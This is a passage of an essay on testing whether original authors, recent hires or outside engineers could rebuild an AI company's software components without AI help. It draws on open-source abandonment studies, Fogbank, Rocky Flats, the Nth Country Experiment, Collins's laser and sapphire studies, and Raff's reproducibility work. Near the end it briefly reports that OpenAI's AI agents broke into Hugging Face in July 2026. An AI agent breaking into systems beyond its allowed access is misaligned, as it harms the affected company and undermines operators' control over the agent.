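A repair can only suggest what would happen in a rebuild, because the two tasks require different knowledge. To repair code, an engineer has to find the right place in somebody else's program and change it without breaking the rest, but she can learn most of the requirements by reading the program. Rebuilding without the source code is harder in that she has to get every requirement from somewhere else and can't check the code for ones she has missed. However, she can choose tools she already knows. A contractor who had never heard of DVC could have built a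 similar pipeline without it, so part of the slowdown would disappear.

The contractors were also further from the codebase than a recent hire would be. They hadn't spent months working at METR, so they resemble outside engineers who have been given the code. The experiment also didn't vary the documentation, so it can't show how much the contractors would have gained from better notes. A company could test this itself quite cheaply by giving two similar hires the same repair and only one of them the design notes.

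Familiarity with the code affected judgement as well as speed. When maintainers graded the same solutions, their grades correlated at 88 to 91%, compared with only 50 to 60% among contractors. Examiners who don't know the component may therefore disagree about whether a hire has passed, unless the standard is measurable, such as whether a run resumes after a tenth of the machines fail.

### Projects that lost all their core developers

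If Naur is right that nobody can revive a program from its documents alone, testing recent hires would be almost pointless. Open-source software offers a large natural experiment on his claim, because volunteers can leave a project at any time and the public record shows who, if anyone, took over.

In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects. They estimated each project's truck factor by finding the smallest group of developers who were the main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of the projects, that group was one person. They counted a developer as gone if her last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one, and a project as abandoned if every core developer had gone.

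By this measure, 315 projects, or 16%, lost all their core developers at some point. New core developers later revived 128 of them, or 41%. In 86% of the revivals one person was enough, and in 64% that person had emerged within a year.

*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, including much less popular ones. About 90% had lost their whole core team at least once, and 27% of those attracted a new core developer. These results probably differ from the earlier ones because Avelino and colleagues started from the 500 most popular projects in each of six programming languages. In the earlier study, revived projects were younger than the others when their developers left, but in *Myth* they were older.

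The survival rate reflects both the difficulty of the work and the shortage of volunteers. A project may stay abandoned because it was already finished or because nobody cared about it, so these numbers are not success rates for people who tried to understand orphaned code. A company can solve the shortage of volunteers by assigning someone.

The revivals also need some care as evidence about Naur's claim. In 52% of them, all the new core developers had contributed to the project before the old ones left, so they probably already had some of the old team's understanding. In another 41%, about 52 projects, all the new core developers made their first change after the old ones had left.

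Even the newcomers had more than documents to work from. They had the complete source code, and many knew the program as users. Avelino and colleagues surveyed the new core developers and received 33 replies. The most common reason for taking over was that the respondent used the software (53%). When asked what had helped, 41% mentioned friendly and active owners or members. One respondent credited a maintainer's responsiveness, and another a developer's kindness to his first contributions. Only two people mentioned clean, well-designed code, and documentation is not among the twelve kinds of help the researchers list. The question was open-ended, so respondents may have used documentation without mentioning it, but contact with people clearly mattered to them.

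The obstacles the surveyed developers named give less support to Naur's view. The most common was lack of time, with seven mentions, followed by trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code, with five. Three people mentioned a lack of experience. If a departed team's program were almost impossible to understand, more of them would probably have complained about it. However, the survey went only to people who had become core developers, so it missed anyone who gave up because they couldn't understand the code.

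Whether a project counts as "revived" depends on its core developers, and a developer counts as core if she is the main author of enough files. Nobody checked whether her changes fitted the original design or slowly ruined it, as happened to the compiler in Naur's example. That compiler would have counted as healthy for most of its ten years of decline.

On balance, these results make it very hard to defend the claim that keeping a program alive and changing it is "impossible" for newcomers, at least when they have the code, plenty of time and a reason to care. The results don't show that newcomers can recover the old team's understanding, and they offer little guidance on a rebuild test in which hires may read the design notes but not the code. The closest cases to such a test come from factories, where an organisation had to make something again after the production line was gone.

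### Fogbank: few records and a missing impurity

Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, shut the production facilities in the 1990s and later dismantled all but a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began planning to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed more Fogbank.

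According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, NNSA no longer knew how to make the material. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. NNSA recognised the danger and sensibly planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute that was easier to make.

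The new plant started about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other weapons. After work resumed there in 2004, the staff found that certain techniques had a large effect on the quality of the product. This was exactly what they needed to learn, but they did less of this work than planned. NNSA dropped the substitute at first, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

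In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with its final batches. A crash programme called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay.

NNSA rejected part of this account. In an August 2009 FAQ, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published in full as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied losing the recipe or forgetting how to make the material. It said it had faced the usual difficulties of starting up a complex production process, although the retirement of experienced staff "did complicate the task". It also said the new Fogbank was as good as the original or better.

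A 2009 article from one of NNSA's own laboratories seems closer to GAO's version. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the article, in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explained that virtually all the institutional knowledge about Fogbank had been lost in the intervening years. NNSA may have meant only that it still had a written recipe, which would not count as transferable documentation if nobody could follow it successfully.

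Lost knowledge was only part of the reason for the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO had found terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise. GAO's findings partly fit that reading, since it observed that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's. With the full two years, the staff might have found the problem before anyone was waiting for the product. The equivalent in a rebuild test would be a team that failed with poor records and too little time, and the examiners would struggle to say which had caused the failure.

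The explanation of what went wrong with the material is the most thinly sourced part of the case. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, the new process included cleaning steps that did not exist when the original makers invented Fogbank. These steps removed a substance that caused an impurity the material needed to work. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, a comment by a group that favours disarmament, points to the Los Alamos article and sums up its lesson as "It's the impurity, stupid!" Historic Mysteries adds that once the new makers understood this, they could control the quality better than their predecessors had.

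If that is right, the original makers presumably didn't know that the impurity mattered. Their successors couldn't have learned this from them, even with complete notes and a call to every retired employee.

Software can work by accident in the same way. Suppose the save-and-restore code uses an old version of a file library that happens to finish writing each file before it starts the next. The authors never noticed that their code depends on this, because it always worked. A hire who follows their design notes but uses the current version of the library, which writes files in any order, will write code that occasionally leaves a half-written checkpoint after a crash.

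Records can protect against this if they include details that nobody thinks are important, such as the exact library versions, settings and hardware. The hire could then copy the original conditions first and investigate afterwards. If a company records only the reasons for its decisions, it will leave out conditions that nobody deliberately chose.

### Rocky Flats: a full archive and some of the people

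By contrast, staff at the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado documented their work thoroughly. The plant produced most of the plutonium pits, or cores, in the American nuclear stockpile between 1952 and 1989. It stopped production after a raid by federal agents, and hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical illustrations went into a vault in Denver. Los Alamos later wanted those boxes because it had orders to make 30 pits a year by 2026.

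*Raiders of the lost archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes the effort to move and digitise the records. About two decades after the first attempt, staff could quickly access around 25% of the technical reports electronically. Bob Putnam, a former head of pit manufacturing at Los Alamos, compared starting production from this archive to "being asked to recreate the Sistine Chapel from da Vinci's drawings". Los Alamos had the records to follow, but making pits still took skill and practice.

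Los Alamos was planning a $2.5 million test, and most people involved did not know that Rocky Flats had done such experiments years before. Some former Rocky Flats employees who now worked at Los Alamos remembered them. Within 20 minutes, staff had found 29 useful documents in the archive, and Los Alamos spent the money on something else. The information was already in the records, but no one looked for it until people remembered that it existed.

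These employees were not an exception. *Knowledge transfer* (Bartman, 2021) profiles five people who had moved from Rocky Flats to Los Alamos. One of them, David Olivas, had managed plutonium metalworking at the plant and said that the plutonium components of every weapon now in the stockpile had come through his shop. He retired, then returned as a contractor, mainly to teach younger staff what he knew. Another, Frank Gibbs, had been lead plutonium development engineer on a warhead and later ran the Los Alamos office responsible for this kind of work.

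Los Alamos had good records and some of the people who made them, so it never had to rely on the archive alone. Its experience is closer to a test in which hires can question the authors than to one in which they can only read. Both articles also come from the laboratory's own magazine, which is unlikely to emphasize cases where the archive didn't help.

Finding the right document gets harder as an archive grows. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes Terrier, an AI tool that lets researchers search more than two million weapons documents by asking questions. Staff had calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index everything by hand. The same issue stresses the need to pass on lessons "that can't be found in manuals or databases", so the laboratory evidently doesn't expect better search to be enough.

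AI companies are likely to organise their internal records in much the same way. If employees normally find incident reports by asking an AI assistant, hires taking a test that bans AI help may never find the one about the storage collapse. Their failure would show that the records are transferable only with the assistant's help. That is useful to know, but a company could easily mistake the failure for a gap in what its engineers had written down.

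### What the hires' result shows

If the hires pass, the company knows that people it already employs could take over from the authors, given the same records and about the same amount of time. This protects the company better than a pass by the authors would, because it still holds if the authors resign.

A pass by recent hires doesn't prove that the records were enough. The hires may have relied on things colleagues told them, such as a story they heard at lunch. They may also be good enough to pass without any internal records, and the company can find that out only by comparing them with similar engineers who lack those records. If someone wrote the notes specially for the test, a pass is also weak evidence about the company's usual record-keeping.

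A log would help with the first of these problems. For every decision that isn't obvious, the hire notes, while she still remembers, whether it came from a particular document, general experience, a conversation or a guess. Suppose the log for a successful rebuild shows that she took the checkpoint format from the design notes, the method for dividing up the data from her last job and the forty-second delay from a colleague. The company then knows that its notes cover the format and that it should write down the reason for the delay before that colleague leaves.

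Hires may fail because the records are poor, but also because they lack general skill or run out of time. Examiners can narrow down the cause by starting from the specific failure. If the rebuilt code brought down the storage system, they can ask an original author to show where in the records a reader could have learned about the delay. If there is no such place, the records are at fault. If there is one but the hire never opened the document, the company has trouble finding its own records, as Los Alamos did before its former Rocky Flats staff spoke up. If she read the page but didn't see why it mattered, either the page was unclear or she lacked the experience to understand it. Giving the page to a second engineer should help show which.

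It is easier to check whether the hires simply ran out of time. The examiners can let them continue after the deadline and record when, if ever, they meet the standard. If they need only three more days, they were probably still getting started at the deadline, but if they are stuck on the same fault a month later, they lack something that more time won't provide.

Sometimes the author looks for the relevant page and realises that she didn't know the answer either. The hires have then found something like the Fogbank impurity, and the company should study the original component while it still works, because nobody on staff can explain why it works.

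Failures of this kind are easy to learn from, because the company can usually fix them by writing things down. The next test will need new people, however, because after a week or two of rebuilding the save-and-restore code, the hires know it better than almost anyone except the original authors.

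## Outside engineers: whether public knowledge is enough

A company that goes bankrupt could lose both its records and the engineers who wrote its software. Whether anyone could then rebuild the software depends on how much a new team could relearn from public sources, such as papers, textbooks, open-source code and conference talks, and from its own work. For example, an engineer who finds no paper on what happens when thousands of machines retry a failed write at once can build a storage system and overload it to find out.

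With unlimited time, people could probably rediscover almost anything people once worked out. A claim that some understanding can be regenerated should therefore state the resources required, such as four engineers, eight months and a cluster of a certain size.

Outside engineers' results are also the easiest to interpret when AI wrote the component. If nobody ever read the AI's save-and-restore code, the original authors have little to remember and the records may contain little explanation, but outsiders start with the same knowledge whether a person or an AI wrote the original.

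### Who counts as an outsider

Engineers who have never worked at a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most advanced models) come closest to testing public knowledge alone, but even they bring experience that isn't in any paper. Someone who has run long simulations on a university supercomputer has probably lost a week's work to a crash and learned from it.

Engineers from a rival AI company are also outsiders, but they may have already built the same kind of component. If they pass, people in the industry still have the knowledge, whether or not it is in public sources. That is reassuring if one company collapses, but much less so if every developer hands its coding to AI and engineers everywhere forget at about the same time.

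A single experienced person can make this difference. Ernest Lawrence invented the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, at Berkeley, and his group published many papers on it. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes how other laboratories in the 1930s still often couldn't build one without a student of Lawrence's. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimenters of the time, hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Tuve's laboratory would have looked like an outside team, but because of that hire, its success couldn't have shown that Lawrence's papers were enough.

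Former employees of the developer are not outsiders, even if they left years ago. Those who worked on the component are original authors who may have forgotten some of it, and the rest resemble recent hires who have lost access to the records. A company in trouble might well ask them for help, so their results could be useful, but examiners shouldn't report them as outsiders' results.

### The Nth Country Experiment

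Four countries had nuclear weapons by early 1964, and officials worried about which would be next, or "Nth". From May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, studied whether a few capable physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified sources. This was very like a rebuild test with outsiders.

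The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published the publicly available details of how the laboratory did it. The first participants were David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two new PhDs with one-year appointments at the laboratory. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the experiment in 1966 when he joined the laboratory's regular staff.

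The laboratory tried hard to keep its own knowledge out of the experiment. Participants could read only open literature and had to take care to avoid classified information. They still held security clearances, because the law classified any weapon design they produced, even one worked out from library books.

They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the laboratory feared that an expert's facial expression might give something away in conversation. An examiner who winces when an outside engineer proposes an immediate retry after a failed write also gives her a hint. The final report described what the participants already knew about nuclear weapons before they started and listed possible leaks they had noticed, but government reviewers removed the details before releasing it.

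The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but at the end of that year the participants had no complete design. They finished their first design at the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966, and a "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. They worked part-time, so the three calendar years came to about three person-years of effort.

Some of the delay came from their choice of the harder of two well-known types of weapon. They picked it partly because it had more potential for development and partly because they found it a "more sophisticated challenging and hence appealing problem". They admitted they could have finished the other type much sooner. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who wrote the laboratory's critique of the design, called this a logical choice for a scientist but pointed out that a government might care more about quick results. Good engineers have similar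 tastes, and if an outside team builds an elegant save-and-restore system when a dull one would have met the standard, its time will overstate how long the job takes.

### Whether the design would have worked

Nobody built the device. Experts at the laboratory judged it on paper, and the basis for their judgement is still secret.

The participants believed that their design was "credible without a test". Decades later, Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the report, had told him the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang" of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) goes further, concluding that three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb.

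Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, disputes this. He quotes the few surviving sentences of Eby and Germain's critique. The laboratory's calculations, made with programs the participants didn't have, disagreed with two of the participants' numbers. Eby and Germain also thought the participants had too little firm information to be confident about the size of the explosion. Wellerstein concludes there is no evidence of success, and his hunch is that the device would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

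The National Security Archive has since published documents that show "no evidence" is too strong. Frank called the experiment a success when he introduced the official briefings about it, and a State Department notice described the design as "workable". Neither statement is independent evidence, since Frank's own laboratory ran the experiment and the State Department was presumably repeating what it had heard.

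Frank and the critics may also both have been right, because a device can explode without doing what its designers predicted. The rules required a "militarily significant" explosion but gave no figure, so even a full account of the design might not settle whether the participants passed. They probably designed something that would have exploded, and probably couldn't have known how well it would work.

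During the briefings somebody asked whether any three physicists could have done it. Frank suggested they couldn't have, because the laboratory selected its staff strictly and its post-docs even more strictly. He said these three "were in the top quartile of US Ph.D. physicists". The United States has many physicists who meet that standard, though a small country might struggle to find three. We also can't tell from one successful team how many similar teams would have failed.

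The participants also had the laboratory's computers and the unclassified reports in its library, which a real Nth country might have lacked. If the developer lends an outside team a cluster for a rebuild test, someone should first remove the company's settings and software. Otherwise the team could learn from a configuration file, for example, that the storage system needs a forty-second delay.

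### Lasers that nobody built from the papers

Outsiders did much worse when they had to build a working device. *The TEA Set*, a 1974 study by the sociologist Harry Collins, followed laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was neither large nor expensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days.

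In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later the staff of the North American laboratories that had helped them. Several of the people he interviewed had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports. The laboratories that learned to build it learned through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had one working.

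Scientists withheld some of the missing information on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to prove that its authors have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists sometimes answered every question from visitors truthfully but volunteered nothing, and visitors rarely knew what to ask.

Openness didn't solve the problem, because the people with working lasers often didn't know why the lasers worked. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory tried to follow the equations and found the machining impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that a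 conversation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

In another case, a British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. It didn't work, and they gave up.

Collins chose this field because he expected unwritten skills to be easy to see there, and he warned that it was probably not typical. He also acknowledged that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. They may have been well on the way to building it on their own, although Collins counts the British laboratory among those that learned through contact.

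He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from people who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Similarly, an engineer from a rival company who has written its save-and-restore code brings far more to a test than one who sat near the people who wrote it, so examiners should ask what engineers have built as well as where they have worked.

### The sapphire measurements

Laser builders agreed that the laser worked, but *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) examines a later result that Western scientists could not repeat and some of them doubted. The Q, or quality factor, of a material indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. A team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. For about twenty years, nobody outside Moscow measured more than about 50 million, although several laboratories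 wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors.

To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a crystal from a thread, sets it vibrating and times the decay. The thread and its clamp also absorb energy, which makes the reading too low.

Much of the method was public. In a 1985 book, the Moscow team explained that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, and included a diagram with a very short thread. But a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic, and scientists at Glasgow University had been using long threads and a different grease.

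In the summer of 1998 some of the Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. They still didn't get a high reading. The Russian left a crystal behind, and in three weeks the Glasgow team tried it with twenty different suspensions without getting above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this crystal wasn't as good as he had said. In June 1999 he came back with another one, and after a further week they measured more than 100 million.

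By working beside him, the Glasgow scientists learned how much grease was enough, which nobody could express in numbers. Some of them used grease from behind their own ears. Above all, they learned patience. They used to accept a result if several runs in a morning agreed, while he would keep making tiny changes for days.

The book contained the right facts, but readers couldn't learn from it how much each one mattered or how long to persist. As a partial remedy, Collins proposes that scientists publish how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes them now. An outside engineer who reads that a method needed 165 attempts would know not to give up after ten.

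The Glasgow team kept going partly because they trusted the Russian after watching him work. A team with only public sources has less reason to persist when its attempts fail. Collins quotes a physicist who had helped build another notoriously difficult laser: "Once you know it will go you can do it."

Twenty years probably overstates the difficulty. Collins blames unwritten knowledge for only some of the delay. The Cold War also kept the scientists apart, and Westerners wondered whether the Russians had better crystals. In July 1999, an Australian group reported an independent replication, using a tungsten wire instead of a silk thread. So at least one team could apparently recreate the technique, although Collins gives no details of how.

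### Later weapons programmes

Countries that built nuclear weapons after the United States had to make the device work as well as design it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that renewed weapons development after a long break would resemble reinvention more than copying. Their main historical evidence, which MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted, is how much work earlier programmes had to repeat:

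| Programme | Help with the design from an earlier programme | Time from start to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | About 3 years |
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed description and diagram | About 4 years |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb | About 5 years |
| France | No known contact with earlier designers | About 5 years |
| China | Very little, though Soviet experts helped with training and equipment | About 9 years |

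The Soviet team tried to copy the American design. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that. He later said that the stolen information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

The British group had worked on the American weapon and hoped to avoid repeating the Americans' work. Its members could describe the components clearly but often didn't know how to make them, since none of them had worked on every part. They also changed the design because they thought it unsafe for their own aircraft, and the weapon they tested differed significantly from the one they had set out to copy.

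Neither team would count as outsiders in a rebuild test, because both had secret information. That makes the amount they had to reinvent more striking. France and China were closer to being outsiders, and they also succeeded. All the first tests abroad seem to have worked.

By contrast, staff at Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, could read the first laboratory's documents, but their first two tests failed. Dennis takes this as a sign that documents weren't enough. But Livermore had chosen not to copy the earlier designs, so the failures were partly due to its ambition.

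The times in the table are a poor measure of how hard it is to design a weapon. They include producing the nuclear material, which was an enormous job, and they depend on how urgently each government wanted the weapon and how much it would spend. For those reasons, MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to say how many months or years a design takes. The evidence supports Dennis's conclusion that lacking the unwritten skills will probably make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it.

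### Why outsiders succeeded in some cases and failed in others

The young physicists in California seem to have done better than the laser builders at a harder problem. Much of the difference is that they could stop at a design. The British group whose copy of a laser failed would have passed a test that ended with the drawings, because they could find nothing wrong with it. As Wellerstein points out, designing a bomb on paper is far easier than producing the material, making the parts and assembling them safely.

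Even experts can underestimate how much engineering remains once the theory is known. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists hadn't expected.

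An outside team that writes a convincing plan for save-and-restore code has therefore done only what the physicists did. Experts may approve a plan in which every machine retries a failed write immediately, and discover the mistake only when thousands of machines do it.

Another difference is that the physicists could read two decades of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, while the British laboratories were trying to build a laser that had been public for about eighteen months. Skills that only a few people have at first can become standard over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but which laboratories could later buy a machine to do.

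Buying the equipment doesn't always replace the skill, however. Iraq made a thorough search of the literature and bought a great deal of specialised equipment for its weapons programme, but it was short of skilled people and still had no bomb in 1991. (An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also set it back.)

Knowing that something is possible helps too. The physicists listed this as an advantage over the scientists of the Second World War, who weren't sure that a bomb could be built. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that later programmes saved resources by concentrating on one approach already known to work. But the laser builders also knew that the laser worked, and most of them had seen one. Knowing that a goal is reachable gives people a reason to keep trying, but doesn't help them find what they are doing wrong.

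Outside engineers in a rebuild test will have the same advantage, since they know that AI companies train large models and recover from crashes. The test is still fair, because after any disaster at a company, people would still remember that its models had existed.

### Rebuilding an AI stack from public sources

Software is easier to regenerate than a laser in one respect, because an engineer who downloads an open-source training library gets exactly the program its authors wrote. A laboratory that copied a laser could never be sure its copy matched. For common components such as checkpointing, much of the skill may already be built into the public code, as it is in a PCR machine.

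The rest is harder to get. Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people pass on by working together, and save-and-restore code could involve all of them:

| Kind of knowledge | Example in save-and-restore code | How outsiders might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: the expert keeps it back, or has no space to print it | The company doesn't publish its rules for retrying failed writes | Cause failures on a test cluster and work out their own rules |
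| Mismatched salience: expert and learner pay attention to different things | A public guide mentions the order of writing files once, in passing | Crash the program in the middle of many saves |
| Ostensive: someone has to point to it | The pattern of slow writes that precedes a failed save | Watch a large number of saves |
| Unrecognised: the expert does it without knowing that it matters | The code relies on an old library that happens to write files in order | Find the problem by accident, or avoid it with a different design |
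| Uncognizable: people can do it but can't explain how | Knowing when a colleague's vague explanation is clear enough to act on | Years of working with other engineers before the test |

Outsiders can learn most of this by trial and error, so the time and hardware each failed attempt uses matter a great deal. The Glasgow scientists could try twenty suspensions in three weeks. An outside team can crash a small cluster twenty times in a day, but it can't go through twenty failed training runs that each occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The parts of a stack that go wrong only at full size will therefore be the hardest to regenerate, even if the papers describe them fairly well.

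Public sources may also leave out the methods that matter most. Developers compete, as the laser laboratories did, and some withhold material, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. Companies have little reason to publish their failures, so an outside team might spend months on a method that the developer abandoned years ago.

Outsiders who succeed will probably build something equivalent but different, which is close to what the ACM now calls replicability. For example, their save-and-restore code might recover from every failure the examiners cause but be unable to read the company's existing checkpoints, because it stores the data in another format. The company could use that code for its next training run, but not to rescue the current one.

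Outside engineers may reproduce what the original code does without reproducing its method. This difference matters more if an AI system wrote the original and found an unusual method. Suppose it discovered a way to save checkpoints in a tenth of the usual time. Outsiders who know only the usual way could write reliable code that takes ten times as long. Whether they pass would depend on whether the standard includes speed.

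### If the outsiders pass, and if they fail

A pass shows that one outside team, given the time and equipment it had, could recreate an equivalent component without the company's help. The company then has a fallback that doesn't depend on its staff or archive. It should also be less confident that the component gives it a lasting lead over its rivals.

A pass by outside engineers does not show that the developer's own staff understand their system. Outsiders could rebuild the save-and-restore code from public sources even if every engineer at the company were approving an AI's changes to it without reading them. The outsiders have never seen the code the company is running, so they can't know whether it contains a fault. A company whose training run has just stopped also gains little from knowing that outsiders could write a substitute in a matter of months.

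If outsiders fail, the public sources may be inadequate, but examiners should first rule out a deadline that was too short. If the Nth Country Experiment had ended after the planned year, the laboratory would have recorded a failure. Outsiders need more time than hires because they have to find or rediscover what hires can read in a design note, and nobody can estimate very well beforehand how much more.

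If more time doesn't help, the examiners can trace the failure as they would with recent hires, but look for the missing answer in public sources. If the answer exists only in an internal incident report, the company holds private knowledge that outsiders couldn't replace within the time and budget of the test. It should then make sure the report is safe and more than one employee understands it.

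## Access: public sources, documents, code and the authors themselves

In the simplest version of a rebuild test, original authors work from memory, recent hires from the company's records and outside engineers from public sources. Examiners could also give outside engineers the company's design notes, or let recent hires question the authors. Who takes the test and what they may consult are separate choices, and both affect what a pass means.

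The lowest access level is public sources, which every team has. The second adds internal documents such as design notes and incident reports, and the third adds the component's source code and the logs of its past runs. At the highest level, the team can talk to the original authors. Examiners can skip a level, and will usually want to let a team talk to the authors without seeing the code.

| What the team may consult | Original authors | Recent hires | Outside engineers |
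|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources only | What do they still know? | Uninformative alone, but useful for comparison | Is public knowledge enough? |
| Internal documents too | Do their notes bring back what they forgot? | Are the records enough for someone who knows the company? | Are the records enough for a stranger? |
| Source code and logs too | Uninformative: they can copy | Uninformative: they can copy | Uninformative: they can copy |
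| Conversation with the authors, but no code | How much does each author depend on the others? | Can the authors train a successor? | Could the authors help another company rebuild it? |

Testing outside engineers with internal documents is unusual but very useful. A recent hire who rebuilds the save-and-restore code may have heard about the forty-second delay from colleagues, but an outsider has had no such conversations. If outsiders pass with the documents and similar outsiders fail without them, the documents probably made the difference.

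Outside engineers would need some help navigating the company's archive. For their comprehension audits, Bodkin and colleagues would give external auditors the kind of onboarding that new technical staff get, over an extended period. An outside engineer who gets that much onboarding becomes more like a recent hire. Examiners can slow this down by teaching her only how to find and open the records and keeping her away from the stack's original authors.

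A test of recent hires who may use only public sources is hard to learn from, because they have picked up an unknown amount of inside knowledge and because no company would take its documents away from its own staff in an emergency. The test is worth running only as a baseline for similar hires who have the documents.

Original authors can normally consult one another, so testing them separately shows examiners who relies on whom. If an author passes only after calling a colleague, the company knows that losing that colleague would make a rebuild harder.

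### Why the finished code spoils the test

Any team that has the finished code can pass the test by retyping it. Even an engineer who tries not to copy will remember what she has read, and she will include the original's delay in her version without having to work out that the code needs one.

Examiners who want to use the code can change the task, for example by asking the team to make the code work with twice as many machines and a new storage system, which the original can't handle. This would be a test of maintenance, like the repairs that METR's contractors attempted, and the result may be what the company most needs to know. Alternatively, examiners could show the team only the neighbouring programs that have to work with the rebuilt component.

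Logs reveal less than code. An engineer can see from the logs that failed writes are always retried after forty seconds, but she still has to find out why there is a delay.

However, teams may struggle to use the logs without AI. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated and had six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement "significantly worse" than a human researcher's. A rebuild team can't use AI agents, so the examiners should give it time to read the logs or choose a manageable sample.

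### What a reply from an author is worth

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) measured how often an outsider could reproduce published work. Between 2012 and 2017 he tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers, writing all the code himself. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He left out papers by friends and colleagues because he might understand their way of writing too well. He also left out any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded. Examiners should withhold the code in a rebuild test for much the same reason.

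Raff reproduced 162 of the papers he attempted, or 63.5%. He also emailed authors about 50 papers, and succeeded with 22 of the 26 where an author replied (85%) and 1 of the 24 where nobody did (4%). None of the 26 features he recorded predicted success better on its own than whether an author replied.

This doesn't mean that a reply raises the chance of success from 4% to 85%. Raff often wrote to authors because a paper was unclear, so the 50 papers were probably harder than the rest. He reproduced 46% of them, compared with 68% of the 205 papers whose authors he didn't contact. That explains why the 4% is so far below the overall rate. There is also a selection effect within the 50, because the authors decided whether to answer. Those who did may have been the ones who wrote careful papers and still remembered their methods. Authors who had lost their notes or doubted their results had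 less reason to reply. Raff also suspects that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying.

A fair estimate of how much help matters would require assigning it at random. Klein and colleagues (2022) did this in *Many Labs 4*, a psychology project in which several laboratories tried to repeat a 1994 experiment on how people react to reminders of their own death. Some laboratories followed a procedure that the original researchers had advised on, and others designed their own from the published description. Neither group found the original effect.

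This is weak evidence against involving authors, though people sometimes cite it, because advice can't help anyone reproduce an effect that isn't there. Klein and colleagues therefore concluded that they couldn't tell from their result whether the authors' involvement helps. A rebuild test avoids this problem because the original component works, or at least the company is running it. Examiners could therefore learn more than either project did by letting half the teams, chosen at random, ask the authors questions.

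Raff's other results suggest that internal documents should state settings and include even minor details. He did better with papers that stated their settings, and when he failed, it was often because the paper had left out a step or a "minor" detail that made a big difference. He worked without the authors' code, and whether they had published it made no significant difference to how well he did. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its documents are good because it has kept the code.

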